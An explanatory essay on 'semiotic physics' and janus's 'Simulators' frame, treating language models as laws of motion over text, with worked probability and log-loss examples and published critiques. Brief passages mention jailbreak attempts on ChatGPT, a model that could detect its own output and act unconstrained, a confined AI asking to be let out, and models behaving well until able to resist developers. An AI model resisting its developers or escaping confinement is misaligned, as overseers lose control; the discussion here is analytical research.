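# Semiotic physics: language models as laws of motion over text

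## What semiotic physics was, and the ideas it borrowed

Semiotic physics was a way of studying language models that a small group of AI alignment researchers proposed in 2022 and 2023. A language model is a program that predicts text (ChatGPT runs on one), and alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The group's central idea was that a language model is like a law of physics, and text is like the objects that move according to that law. A language model can continue a sonnet or a quarrel between two pirates without being the poet or either pirate, just as Newton's law of gravitation applies to every planet without being a planet. The group called the model a simulator and called the characters and things in its text simulacra.

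Jan K, in *[Simulators seminar sequence] #2 Semiotic physics* (2023), defined semiotic physics as a search for the basic laws that govern signs and symbols, much as physics looks for the laws of matter. The search was motivated by how little people understood about why language models write what they do. For example, a model from OpenAI's GPT family had written a comic story, in the clipped line-by-line style of internet message boards, about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had argued that the company's chatbot was a person. Nobody could explain why the model produced that exact story, identify the properties of a prompt that determine how it continues, or say how to change them to get a different result.

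Jan K thought the two available explanations were inadequate. One is that the program happened to draw those words at random from the model's predictions, and the other is that the training data made them likely. Both apply to any text the model might write, so neither explains why it wrote this one. Jan K compared them to saying that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will win its next game, which is probably correct but explains none of the moves. The hope was that physics could supply concepts for the level in between. A mature semiotic physics might explain that a text went one way rather than another because of the "attractor landscape" around it, but Jan K admitted that the theory could not yet give such explanations in any detail.

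### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One pass through the network takes a stretch of text and outputs only the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 0.4, "floor" 0.2 and "committee" one in a million.

To produce a text, a second, simple program draws one token at random according to the list, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new list. The draw is called sampling, and the repeated cycle is called the autoregressive loop. Each token drawn becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later list, so an early chance event can affect everything that follows. If the program makes the one-in-a-million draw, the story is now about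 a cat that sat on a committee, and the model continues it as it would any other story. The text is the model's only record of what has happened. Engineers do store intermediate results to save computing time, but the text fully determines those results.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Earlier text that no longer fits in the window has no influence. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a window of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are roughly $10^{4814}$ ways to fill the window. No table could hold a list of probabilities for each of them, so the model has to compute the list from regularities it learned in training. A physics of text would have to describe these regularities.

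Users can also adjust how adventurous the draw is. The network gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$, odds of four to one. At $T = 0.5$ the odds become sixteen to one, and at $T = 2$ they fall to two to one. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1, so in the limit the loop no longer involves chance. The term "temperature" is an earlier borrowing from physics, where the same formula, with energies in place of scores and the sign changed, gives the probability that an object at a given temperature is in each of its possible states.

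Everything so far describes a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. Assistants such as ChatGPT start as base models and then get further training that rewards helpful replies. In the analogy, this training changes the law of motion. Jan K suggested taking care during training not to damage a model's properties as a simulator. The group mostly had base models in mind, so a measurement on an assistant is weak evidence about the systems they were describing.

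### What came from dynamical systems theory

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time by a fixed rule, like the planets going around the sun. Its state is everything one has to know now to work out what happens next. A pendulum's state includes its speed and direction as well as its position, because a photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing does not show whether it is moving left, moving right, or hanging still.

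Text raises the same difficulty. A single word such as "the" reveals very little about the next word, while all the text in the window determines the probability of every possible next word. Jan K nevertheless used "state" for the single token and "trajectory" for the prompt plus everything generated so far. This choice met resistance inside the group even before publication.

The transition rule takes a system from one moment to the next. Coffee in a room at 20 degrees might lose a tenth of its excess heat every minute, so it cools from 80 degrees to 74 and then to 68.6. That rule is deterministic, whereas a language model's rule gives only probabilities for the next token, which is then sampled from them. A grain of pollen in water is a closer parallel, because water molecules constantly hit it and its current position determines only the probabilities of where it will be a second later.

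An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a system moves from many different starting points. For example, coffee left long enough in a 20-degree room ends up at 20 degrees, whether it started hot or iced. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin, much as a lake's basin is the land from which rain drains into it. The counterpart in text would be a continuation that many different prompts lead to. In one of Jan K's examples, people who tried to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules got back some version of "I am a language model trained by OpenAI".

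Chaos is the opposite tendency. A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. If it is released twice from almost the same position, the two motions soon become very different, even though no chance is involved. Two runs of a language model from the same prompt also usually diverge, but they do so because the random draws differ, which is not chaos in the strict sense. To look for chaos, one has to remove the randomness, for instance by setting the temperature to zero, and then make a small change to the prompt. Jan K's examples included such a case, a story that a model writes at temperature zero from a prompt containing an arbitrary seed.

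The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on all this. If two trajectories start a small distance $\delta_0$ apart, then for a while their distance at time $t$ is about

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 \, e^{\lambda t}$$

and $\lambda$ is the exponent. Take a double pendulum for which the gap doubles every second. Then $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per second, and a gap of a tenth of a millimeter grows to ten centimeters in ten seconds. When $\lambda$ is negative the trajectories converge. Two cups of the coffee above, poured at different temperatures, have $\lambda = \ln 0.9$, about −0.105 per minute. Jan K glossed the exponent for text as how fast a model "loses track of" what it originally received.

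This idea is harder to borrow than the transition rule was, because texts have no obvious distance between them, as temperatures and positions do. "The meeting is on" and "The meeting is off" differ by one word but mean opposite things. Jan K proposed measuring distance with embedding software, which converts texts into lists of numbers and tends to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. This is workable, but any exponent computed this way depends on the embedding software as well as the language model.

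### Why "semiotic"

Semiotics is the study of signs. A sign is anything that stands for something else to an interpreter, as smoke stands for fire and the word "cat" stands for an animal. The thing it stands for is usually absent, and usually has far more detail than the sign.

Jan K emphasized that richness. The name "Donald Trump" is two words long, but a full description of the man would not fit in any prompt. The equations of physics act directly on things and need no store of facts about the world, while a language model receives only names and has to supply most of what they refer to from its training. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion in quantum mechanics, is short and works on an enormously detailed state, whereas a language model is a huge, complicated function that works on a page or two of text. Jan K spelled out this contrast, which is a fair reason to doubt that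 anyone will find laws of text as compact as those in physics textbooks.

Otherwise the group took little from the field of semiotics. A footnote on the philosophy of language mentions Ferdinand de Saussure, one of the field's founders. The mathematics doesn't use semiotic theory, so the name "the dynamics of generated text" would have described the work about as well.

### Who and when

The pseudonymous janus worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, when writing "Simulators", the essay from which the group took its idea of the model as a law. Jan K is Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who published the account of semiotic physics and took full responsibility when readers found mistakes in it. Another pseudonymous member, metasemi, wrote a note explaining the idea with less mathematics. Michael Oesterle and metasemi both argued over the definition of "state" before the first version came out.

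A language model also wrote parts of the post, working from model-written summaries of a seminar transcript. The human members edited the text for accuracy but left in many of its oddities. Jan K labeled the work exploratory and asked readers to treat the series as incomplete notes, a caveat that matters because the mathematics has gaps.

- February 2021: "Multiversal views on language models", an essay on generated text as a branching tree of possible continuations.
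- 2 September 2022: "Simulators", by janus.
- Autumn 2022: the seminar, a series of meetings on the theory in "Simulators".
- 3 January 2023: first version of the semiotic physics post.
- By 21 February 2023: metasemi's explanatory note, to which the revised post refers its readers.
- 21 February 2023: revised version of the post, with both mathematical propositions restated and a proof added for the second.

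### Four labels for the claims

Jan K acknowledged in a footnote that borrowing a term like "attractor landscape" from physics contributes nothing toward a solution without solid mathematics and effective algorithms. The support for the claims of semiotic physics varies a good deal, and each claim can be labeled as measured, proved, illustrated by example, or metaphor.

A claim is measured if someone ran a model and recorded numbers that could have contradicted it. Jan K did this with imitation coin flips, using the probabilities that ada, a small OpenAI model, assigned to sequences of 0s and 1s. A claim is proved if it follows validly from stated assumptions. It then holds for every model that satisfies them, but only measurement can show whether a given model does. Measurement and proof can also refute a claim, and a single counterexample refutes a general proposition.

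Illustration by example is weaker because it presents an output or two that fit the claim without counting the ones that don't. Jan K argued this way when he wrote that the opening of a news broadcast has a lower Lyapunov exponent than a story generated from an arbitrary seed, supporting the claim with two cases picked because they seemed to show the difference.

A term borrowed from physics is a metaphor if no quantity or theorem comes with it. One example is the comparison of sampling to the collapse of a quantum wave, which Jan K also made. Metaphors can still help people decide what to investigate, and a claim can later be reclassified. For instance, "attractor" remains a metaphor when applied to text until someone defines a distance between texts, starts a model from many different prompts, and checks whether the continuations get closer together.

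## The language model as a law of physics for text: janus, 2021 to 2022

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, janus spent hundreds of hours writing with it. Until then, janus had been an amateur optics researcher who studied interference patterns in light, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's collected essays. That background may be why janus compared the model mostly to physics.

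### A tree of texts

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) starts from the step in the autoregressive loop where the program draws a token. A different draw would have led to a different text. A writer who keeps several draws and continues each one gets a tree that branches from the prompt, and each path from the prompt to the end of a branch is a complete text. Reynolds and McDonell called the language model a multiverse generator.

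*First Cloth* (2026), a record of the first run of a recent writing tool, has a small example. A person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the most probable next word, according to a GPT-4 base model, was "working", with a log-probability of −1.88. That is $e^{-1.88}$, or about 15%, so 85% of the probability was on other words, which a single run would never have shown. The tree also grows quickly. Keeping five continuations at each of ten steps gives $5^{10}$ texts, nearly ten million. The probability of any one branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

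$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The analogy compares text generation to Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement. On Everett's view, all of the results happen, each in its own branch of the universe, and an observer sees only one branch. The model's list of probabilities corresponds to the quantum state, and the reader of a single generated text corresponds to the observer in one branch. The analogy covers the branching and the probabilities but not much else. Quantum possibilities can interfere and cancel each other out, which nothing in a tree of texts does. Branching also isn't special to language, since a chess program explores a tree of possible continuations too.

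Reynolds and McDonell also pointed out that a text has multiple possible presents as well as multiple possible futures. If a story begins with a woman burning a letter, the story could continue in many ways, and the letter could have come from a lover or from the tax office. A later sentence may settle which. They thought people read and write fiction in the same way, by keeping several versions in mind.

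They built a writing program, later known as Loom, around the tree. One view shows the tree, and another shows a single branch as ordinary prose. The user chooses how many continuations to generate and how long they should be, reads them, and picks one to continue. Reynolds and McDonell also described adaptive branching, in which the program branches more where the probability is spread over many tokens and less where one token dominates, as "time" does after "Once upon a". The documentation, *loom*, describes the program as "an interface for writing branching texts with generative language models".

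Five people beta-tested the tool, but there was no controlled comparison with an ordinary text editor. The 2021 paper is therefore evidence that the idea leads to a working tool, but not that the tool helps anyone write better. The tool was useful for semiotic physics because someone who reads twenty continuations of one prompt side by side can start to separate what the prompt fixed from what came from random sampling, which a single continuation can't show.

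### "More like a semantic physics than an agent"

A blog post by janus, "Language models are multiverse generators", discussed the same ideas. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a short recommendation of the post, compared the models to the laws that drive a branching multiverse, which shifts attention from the tree to the rule that generates it.

janus also described the rule in an outline for a longer essay, *Simulators*, and gave the outline to GPT-3 to continue. In it, janus wrote "More like a semantic physics than an agent" and then explained that GPT learns a very general transition rule for the sequences in its training data. The outline is undated, but it mentions Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and "foundation models", a term from August 2021, so janus probably wrote it between then and September 2022.

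janus wrote the phrase, which is in the prompt. GPT-3 then turned the outline into prose, including a sentence that compared the model's computation to "a disembodied dynamical law". The outline had already supplied that idea, so the sentence is not evidence that GPT-3 had insight into itself. A person also chose among the candidate continuations. The page reports 196.82 bits of selection over 1,455 tokens, where choosing one of eight continuations counts as three bits. This is equivalent to about 197 choices between two options, or about one every seven tokens.

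### Why the existing categories fit badly

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, included some of GPT-3's prose and argued at length that people were putting GPT in the wrong category. By "GPT" janus meant any model of this type that a developer trains to predict the next token.

Most theory about dangerous AI concerned agents, systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. GPT-3 could write characters who plan and persuade, but one prompt could produce a character and the next that character's enemy, and both disappeared when the scene changed. The writer Gwern Branwen had said that long-time users come to think of GPT as an agent that only cares about playing roles. To janus, this was like describing physics as an agent that only cares about moving the universe according to the laws of physics. The agent adds nothing to the description and suggests false predictions. An agent that valued accurate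 prediction would have reason to make its future texts easier to predict, for instance by steering them toward repetition. But training doesn't reward steering, because the model predicts texts that already exist and its predictions never change what comes next.

This is a good argument about what training rewards, but it doesn't show what a network ends up doing. Janus acknowledged that the account assumes the network learned to do what the training objective rewards. With that assumption, janus proposed the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the limit of its own abilities. A good predictor can also predict things that aren't agents, such as the weather.

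An oracle, in the same literature, is a system built to give true answers. GPT's training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, and a model that could write only true statements would be bad at imitating celebrities on Twitter, who sometimes write false ones. The oracle picture also hides how GPT generates text over time. Training on the sentence "The answer is a question" pairs "The" with "answer", then "The answer" with "is", and so on, so a word that is the answer in one pair becomes part of the question in the next. This is why the model's output can go back in as input and the process can run indefinitely.

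A tool is built for one task, and a genie carries out commands. GPT can serve as either, but it is not trained for either role, and following instructions is only one of many patterns in human writing.

Behavior cloning, which means learning a skill from recordings of someone performing it, comes closest, and janus accepted that the label is technically correct. But it suggests a copy of one performer. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occur in the training data, and the prompt changes with every token. The label also suggests that a copy can't outperform the original. janus disputed this by citing the Decision Transformer, a system that supposedly learned to play at the highest level from recordings of random play. A researcher who had run those experiments commented that, with only random data, the system reached 4% of its performance with expert data, and janus accepted the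 correction. A predictor may still learn more from a whole collection of examples than any single example contains, but janus's main evidence for this was wrong.

### The rule and the things it governs

Instead, janus proposed the category of simulator. One of the essay's examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. It is distinct from the rule, which doesn't move. GPT corresponds to the rule, and its simulacra to the gliders.

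A second example is a school exam. When a student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics can't produce a passing answer, because another student passes under the same laws. Yet people routinely gave GPT-3 one prompt, got a bad answer, and reported that GPT-3 couldn't do the task. If ability depends on the prompt, a failed test is mostly evidence about one configuration of text. janus tested this in other work. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* reports that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of Python's sorting function, and that prompts of this type got better results than OpenAI had reported. This supports the practical advice, but the advice doesn't depend on the physics analogy, since anyone who thinks of GPT as a predictor of documents would give it too.

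The exam example has a flaw that janus acknowledged. A student's knowledge is in the student, not in the laws of physics, but GPT's knowledge of history is mostly in the network, which plays the role of the laws. A ten-word prompt only activates some of that knowledge.

### Why log-loss rewards the right probabilities

So far this is an analogy. The essay's more technical argument is about what janus called the simulation objective, which is to match how likely one piece of text is to follow another in the training data.

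During training, a program compares the model's list of probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability $p$, the penalty is $-\ln p$, called the log-loss. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Suppose that after the words "The coin came up", the source of the training text continues with "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30%. The table compares the log-loss with a simpler score, the average probability the model gave to the word that came next.

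| Probability given to "heads" | Average log-loss (lower is better) | Average probability given to the actual word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.70 |

The simpler score rewards exaggeration and is highest for a model that always says "heads". Log-loss is lowest at 0.7, the true frequency. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it is easy to show that log-loss has it in general. Let $q_i$ be the true probability of token $i$ and $p_i$ the model's. The average loss of the model, minus the average loss of a model that uses the true probabilities, is

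$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i + \sum_i q_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For any positive number $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, and the two sides are equal only when $t = 1$. With $t = p_i/q_i$, this gives

$$\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \le \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \le 0$$

so the difference in loss is never negative, and it is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. The same reasoning applies after every stretch of text that the source can produce. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore has the right list every time, and because the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, texts sampled from it at temperature 1 would have exactly the same distribution as the source.

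This part of the argument is a theorem, which janus didn't claim to have discovered. It applies to any predictor with this loss, whatever kind of data it predicts.

### "Solving for physics"

The essay's section "Solving for physics" connects this theorem to the discovery of natural laws. The laws of physics stay the same while the conditions vary, and everything people know about them comes from trajectories, meaning situations and what followed. With unlimited trajectories from every possible starting condition, nobody would need a theory, because a table of how often each outcome followed each condition would contain the same information. If the table has regularities, a much shorter description can replace it, and physicists try to find that description. In janus's view, guessing the right theory is equivalent to minimizing predictive loss. Anyone who has the theory can run it forward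 from conditions that nobody has observed.

Training on text would then be an attempt to work out the law behind that text, which janus called its "(semantic) physics". This is the strongest form of the idea because it explains why a model can continue a conversation between two characters who have never met in any book. A rule would help the model do this in a way that a list of past texts would not.

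The weak point is the condition about unlimited trajectories from every starting point. Even a window as small as GPT-2's can hold so many possible texts that no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Many rules fit the existing texts but give different predictions for other possible texts. Log-loss can't distinguish between these rules, so which one the model learns depends on the design of the network and the details of training. janus listed this as an unsolved problem, along with the fact that a text leaves out most of what caused it. The author's mood and the events in the street outside affect the next word but aren't on the page. Learning from such text is like inferring the laws of motion from photographs with most of the planets cropped out. The model can still give good probabilities, but they are averages over everything the text omits.

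### What a low loss leaves open

The theorem is about a perfect predictor, and no real model is perfect. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (ryan_greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model can predict real text almost perfectly and still generate garbage. For example, a good model could be given an extra token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step until it appears, and then produces nothing else. This adds only $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01 per token, to the loss on real text. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the extra token with probability $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. The loss would be the same whatever the model produced after the extra token, since real text never contains it.

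His other example has no extra loss. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30. The hash is easy to compute from those tokens but practically impossible to work out before they are written. The model has to write the hash first, so in the documents it generates, the hash doesn't match the text that follows, as it would in a real document. By token 60 the model could therefore detect that it is reading its own output, and the training loss doesn't constrain what it does next. Both examples are artificial, but they refute the inference that a model with low loss must be a faithful simulator, which janus's wording had encouraged. Greenblatt thought that real models had the problem too, since they often fall into repetition that human writers almost never produce, but he wasn't confident in this interpretation.

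Log-loss also doesn't measure how the network works inside. It scores only the list of probabilities, so two programs that output the same lists get the same loss however they compute them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Simulators* that readers had drawn conclusions about the model's thinking that the argument doesn't support. An actor can play a medieval monk without a monk's mind running inside, by thinking about the period and about which scenes will be hard to perform. Likewise, a network that predicts a monk's next word may do a lot of work that is nothing like being a monk. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed about the network but didn't remember reading any claim to the contrary in the essay. Joe Collman, another commenter, suggested saying that GPT "currently produces simulations", which describes the output without specifying the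 mechanism.

I would side with Shah on the text and Habryka on its effect.

### Readers who took "physics" literally

The other common misunderstanding was that the model contains a simulation of the physical world. On this reading, GPT keeps track of something like the state of the Earth, moves it forward a moment, and reads off the next word. Charlie Steiner called this the biggest pitfall of the simulator idea. He explained that the simulated world is meant to be the text itself, and that GPT has learned how one state of the text leads to the next. In the discussion of ryan_greenblatt's post, Lawrence Chan blamed the vocabulary. By his count, the essay used the word "physics" 47 times, and only the first few uses made it clear that it was a metaphor.

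The confusion reached LessWrong's own reference page on simulator theory, which said that the model learns the mechanics underlying our world. Habryka quoted the page as an example, and Shah and Collman agreed that it was wrong. The essay was partly responsible, because its statement that a model can learn the "conditional structure of the universe" is easy to take literally.

A model of text predicts what people write, which can differ from what is true. Crashes make up a far larger share of the flights described in newspapers than of actual flights, and a perfect model of newspapers would reproduce the newspapers' frequency. If most writers repeat a false belief about the brain, the model should predict that the next writer will repeat it too. The dynamics of text contain a good deal of information about the world, because people write about the world, but they also include writers' errors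 and the conventions of storytelling.

The word "simulation" suggests one definite scene, even to readers who understand the metaphor. Greenblatt's example was a prompt that begins like a news report and describes the American senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few samples, he estimated that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The model's prediction still has to cover every author and date that fit, so it is a mixture of many possible sources, much like the open readings that Reynolds and McDonell had described two years earlier. Greenblatt preferred to call the model a predictor.

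Habryka doubted that the simulator idea predicts anything, because almost any system that runs in steps could be called a simulator in this loose sense, including DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Steiner answered that a model trained on a distribution of texts picks up the style it is given, whereas AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, will not go on to play like Carlsen. Shah restated the idea as a rule for predicting base models, which is to work out which real process most probably wrote the text so far and expect what that process would write next. He added that the rule fails in some cases, such as when the next words are the prime factors of a huge number, which the author knew but the model can't compute.

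Shah's rule is specific enough to test, but *Simulators* includes no experiment that tests it. The essay relies on argument and janus's long experience with GPT-3, and janus later described its content as mostly obvious and uncontroversial. Afterward, janus measured output probabilities while studying how assistant training narrows a model's answers.

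## Text generation as a formal dynamical system: the seminar of 2022 to 2023

The seminar met in the autumn of 2022 to develop janus's picture into a theory with definitions and, its members hoped, theorems. Everyone had read *Simulators* beforehand. The members wanted language models to help with alignment research, and they doubted that anyone could rely on such help without knowing what determines a model's output.

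The crude version of this plan is to prompt a strong model with "the solution to the alignment problem is" and read the continuation. The members expected that to fail, because models make things up, reason poorly and are hard to steer. They thought a proper theory of simulators might let a researcher write a prompt that a model would reliably continue with useful research. They also saw some safety advantages in base models. Because training rewards a base model for prediction, not for surviving or achieving anything, they worried less that it would behave well only until it was strong enough to resist its developers. They hoped to make that case more rigorous later.

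They also wrote down a few assumptions, which some members held more firmly than others, and agreed not to argue about them during the meetings. One was that much of the alignment problem is confusion about concepts, so progress means moving from philosophy to mathematics, then to algorithms and working code. Another was that GPT-like models would more likely than not be a core part of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. A third was that AI could speed up alignment research. One reader called this wishful thinking and a way of avoiding the hard parts of the problem. janus replied that GPT-3 had already transformed janus's work, and gave the seminar as another example. janus said GPT had supplied some of the post's propositions, proof sketches and prose.

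janus didn't specify which ones. The first version of the post stated two propositions, both of them wrong as stated, and the human editors published them anyway. Whoever or whatever wrote the faulty versions, this is a discouraging result for a plan that depends on people checking machine-written research. One part of the trouble was certainly human. The first version left a proof "to the reader as an exercise", and Jan K later apologized for that line as his own joke.

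### Three questions about one story

The comic story about Blake Lemoine illustrates the post's three questions. The narrator, a lawyer, gets a call in the middle of the night from a frantic Google employee because the company's chatbot, LaMDA, has become sentient and wants legal representation. The first question is why the employee phones instead of writing a letter. The second is whether the message-board format, Lemoine's name or the word "sentient" most influences what follows. The third is what to change so that the story moves to a courtroom.

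Jan K wrote that semiotic physics could partially answer the first two questions, and perhaps the third. To do this, he needed terms precise enough to calculate with.

### From a list of tokens to a running text

A made-up language model with only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", is enough to show how the definitions work.

The alphabet $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all tokens, and $N$ is their number. Here $N = 3$.

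A trajectory is a finite sequence of tokens, $\bar{s} = (s_1, \dots, s_M)$. It includes the prompt. The symbol $\mathcal{T}^*$ stands for the set of all trajectories, including the empty one, $\varnothing$. A model with a context window of $L$ tokens can only take in trajectories up to that length, so for practical purposes

$$\mathcal{T}^* = \bigcup_{l=0}^{L} \mathcal{T}^l$$

If the toy model has a window of four tokens, this set has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ members. For GPT-2, roughly $10^{4814}$ trajectories fill the whole window, and all the shorter ones together add only about 0.002% to that number. Jan K compared the total with a rough count of the possible states of the physical universe, between $10^{10^{77}}$ and $10^{10^{81}}$, which is vastly larger.

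Most of those texts are nonsense. Some are grammatical but absurd, such as his example "The hair eats the bagel", and others make sense despite bad grammar. Only a small fraction are sentences someone might plausibly write about the actual world. Jan K also claimed that the share of texts on which a model predicts well grows faster than its training set does. He gave no measurement of this, and it would be hard to measure without first deciding what counts as a good prediction for a text that nobody has written.

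The transition rule is a function $\theta : \mathcal{T}^* \to \Delta\mathcal{T}$, where $\Delta\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all ways to divide a total probability of 1 among the tokens. The function takes a trajectory and returns one such division. In a real model, the trained network computes it. The toy model can use a table:

| Text so far | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
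| ends in a single "yes" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ends in "yes yes" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rule treats "yes", "no" and "maybe" alike. The last token has a 0.4 chance of being repeated, or 0.9 if it has already appeared twice in a row. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing more than the state, which was Jan K's term for the last token.

The sampling procedure $\phi : \mathcal{T}^* \to \mathcal{T}$ picks the next token. The evolution operator $\psi$ then attaches it to the end of the trajectory:

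$$\psi(\bar{s}) = \bar{s}\,\phi(\bar{s})$$

Applying the operator $n$ times, written $\psi^{(n)}$, adds $n$ tokens. This is the autoregressive loop in symbols.

Suppose the prompt is "maybe", and the transition rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.4. To sample, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if it is below 0.3, "no" if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and "maybe" otherwise. It draws 0.12, so the text becomes "maybe yes". The probabilities are now 0.4 for "yes", 0.3 for "no" and 0.3 for "maybe", and a draw of 0.25 gives "yes" again. Because the text now ends in "yes yes", the probability of "yes" rises to 0.9, and a draw of 0.71 produces a third "yes", where one step earlier it would have produced "maybe".

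The probability of this continuation is the product of the three probabilities along the way, just as for a branch in the tree of texts:

$$P\big(\psi^{(3)}(\text{maybe}) = \text{maybe yes yes yes}\big) = 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.108$$

The continuation "yes no yes" has a probability of $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The toy model is four times as likely to write the repetitive text, although the first token is equally likely in both. Jan K used this product as the basis for two propositions about the probability of getting from one token to another in a given number of steps.

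The symbols distinguish two things that people often call "GPT": the network, $\theta$, which only computes probabilities, and the loop, $\psi$, which generates text. In *a note on semiotic physics*, metasemi quoted janus's complaint that people point to the network when they are concerned about the loop. metasemi compared the growing text to the tape of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a strip. The tape preserves what happened earlier, while the machine's rules stay fixed. By this comparison, a test that takes a single token from a network examines the rules without letting the machine run.

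The definitions have some problems, none of them hard to fix. Jan K called the transition rule a "random function", but his formula always returns the same probabilities for the same text. The randomness comes from $\phi$. His formula for $\phi$ requires only that the chosen token has a probability above zero, so a program could pick the least likely token every time. He uses the actual probabilities only afterward, when he defines the probability of a sequence. A footnote also describes the most common sampling method as "greedy sampling from a multinomial distribution", which confuses two methods. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, while sampling from a multinomial distribution is a random draw. Finally, at the end of the window, $\psi$ would have to produce a trajectory longer than any the formula allows. Real programs deal with this by dropping the oldest tokens.

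### How much of a text is luck

Each random draw adds information that was not in the prompt or the transition rule. A token of probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the example, the first "yes" adds 1.74 bits, the second 1.32 and the third only 0.15, because by then the toy model was almost certain to repeat itself. The whole continuation adds 3.21 bits.

Jan K called these "gratuitous" bits. No fact about the Google employee's call at night exists anywhere until the program draws the tokens that describe it. A real caller's intentions exist before anyone reports them, but a character's may depend on a token that the program hasn't drawn yet. Jan K compared this to a video game that renders a room only when the player opens the door.

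This limits how well any theory could answer the first question. Jan K accepted that there may sometimes be no better reason for a particular output than that it was possible. A theory might still explain why 90% of the continuations involve a lawyer, or why the probability of a phone call goes up after the word "frantic", but it can't explain the part that came from the random number generator. He phrased the first question as one about the exact completion, so it has no full answer for most long texts. It makes more sense as a question about what many runs have in common.

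### Distances between meanings

Everything so far is about tokens. Occasionally a particular string of tokens matters in itself. Jan K's example was "let me out of the box", which would concern safety researchers if a confined AI wrote it. But people usually care about what a text means, and two texts can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

Jan K therefore added two functions. The first, $\mu$, maps a text to a point in a space of meanings $M$. The second, $\delta$, gives the distance between two such points. The distance between two texts $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ is then $\delta(\mu(\bar{s}), \mu(\bar{r}))$.

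Jan K knew that defining $\mu$ raised a problem philosophers had debated for a century. Early analytic philosophers such as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell had hoped that each sentence would pick out something definite in the world. "Run!" is a problem for this view, and so is "The current king of France is bald", because France has no king. Jan K thought the second sentence refers to a pattern of activity in somebody's brain, which is at least part of the physical world. He chose to define $\mu$ with sentence embeddings instead. A popular Python package could already compute them, but he conceded that the approach might be circular. The package uses neural networks trained on text, so one language model would be used to measure the meaning of another's output.

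The post also remarks that the theory can move freely between the two spaces if $\mu$ is "sufficiently well-behaved". One direction is easy, since any distance between meanings is also a distance between the texts that have them. The other is much harder, because treating meanings as a dynamical system of their own requires the current meaning to determine the probabilities of the next one. A good multilingual embedding puts an English sentence and its French translation at almost the same point, but one text will continue in English and the other in French. A similar problem arises when a text stops in the middle of a word. The embedding leaves out details that the next token depends on, so a rule for how meanings follow one another would have to include more than the embedding or rely on averages.

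### What a Lyapunov exponent of a text would be

With a way to measure distance, Jan K could define the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ for text. He also defined a Lyapunov time, the time it takes two trajectories that start close together to become uncorrelated. In physics the Lyapunov time is usually $1/\lambda$, the time in which a small gap grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. For the double pendulum whose gap doubles every second, it is about 1.4 seconds.

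Mathiesen and Cvitanović, in *Lyapunov exponents*, a textbook section on chaotic systems, solve the growth formula for $\lambda$ to estimate the exponent:

$$\lambda \simeq \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\lVert \delta x(t) \rVert}{\lVert \delta x(0) \rVert}$$

Here $\delta x(t)$ is the separation at time $t$. For text, $t$ would count tokens and the separation would be an embedding distance. If two prompts are 0.02 apart and the texts are 0.30 apart after 50 generated tokens, then $\lambda = \ln(15)/50$, or about 0.054 per token, and the Lyapunov time is about 18 tokens.

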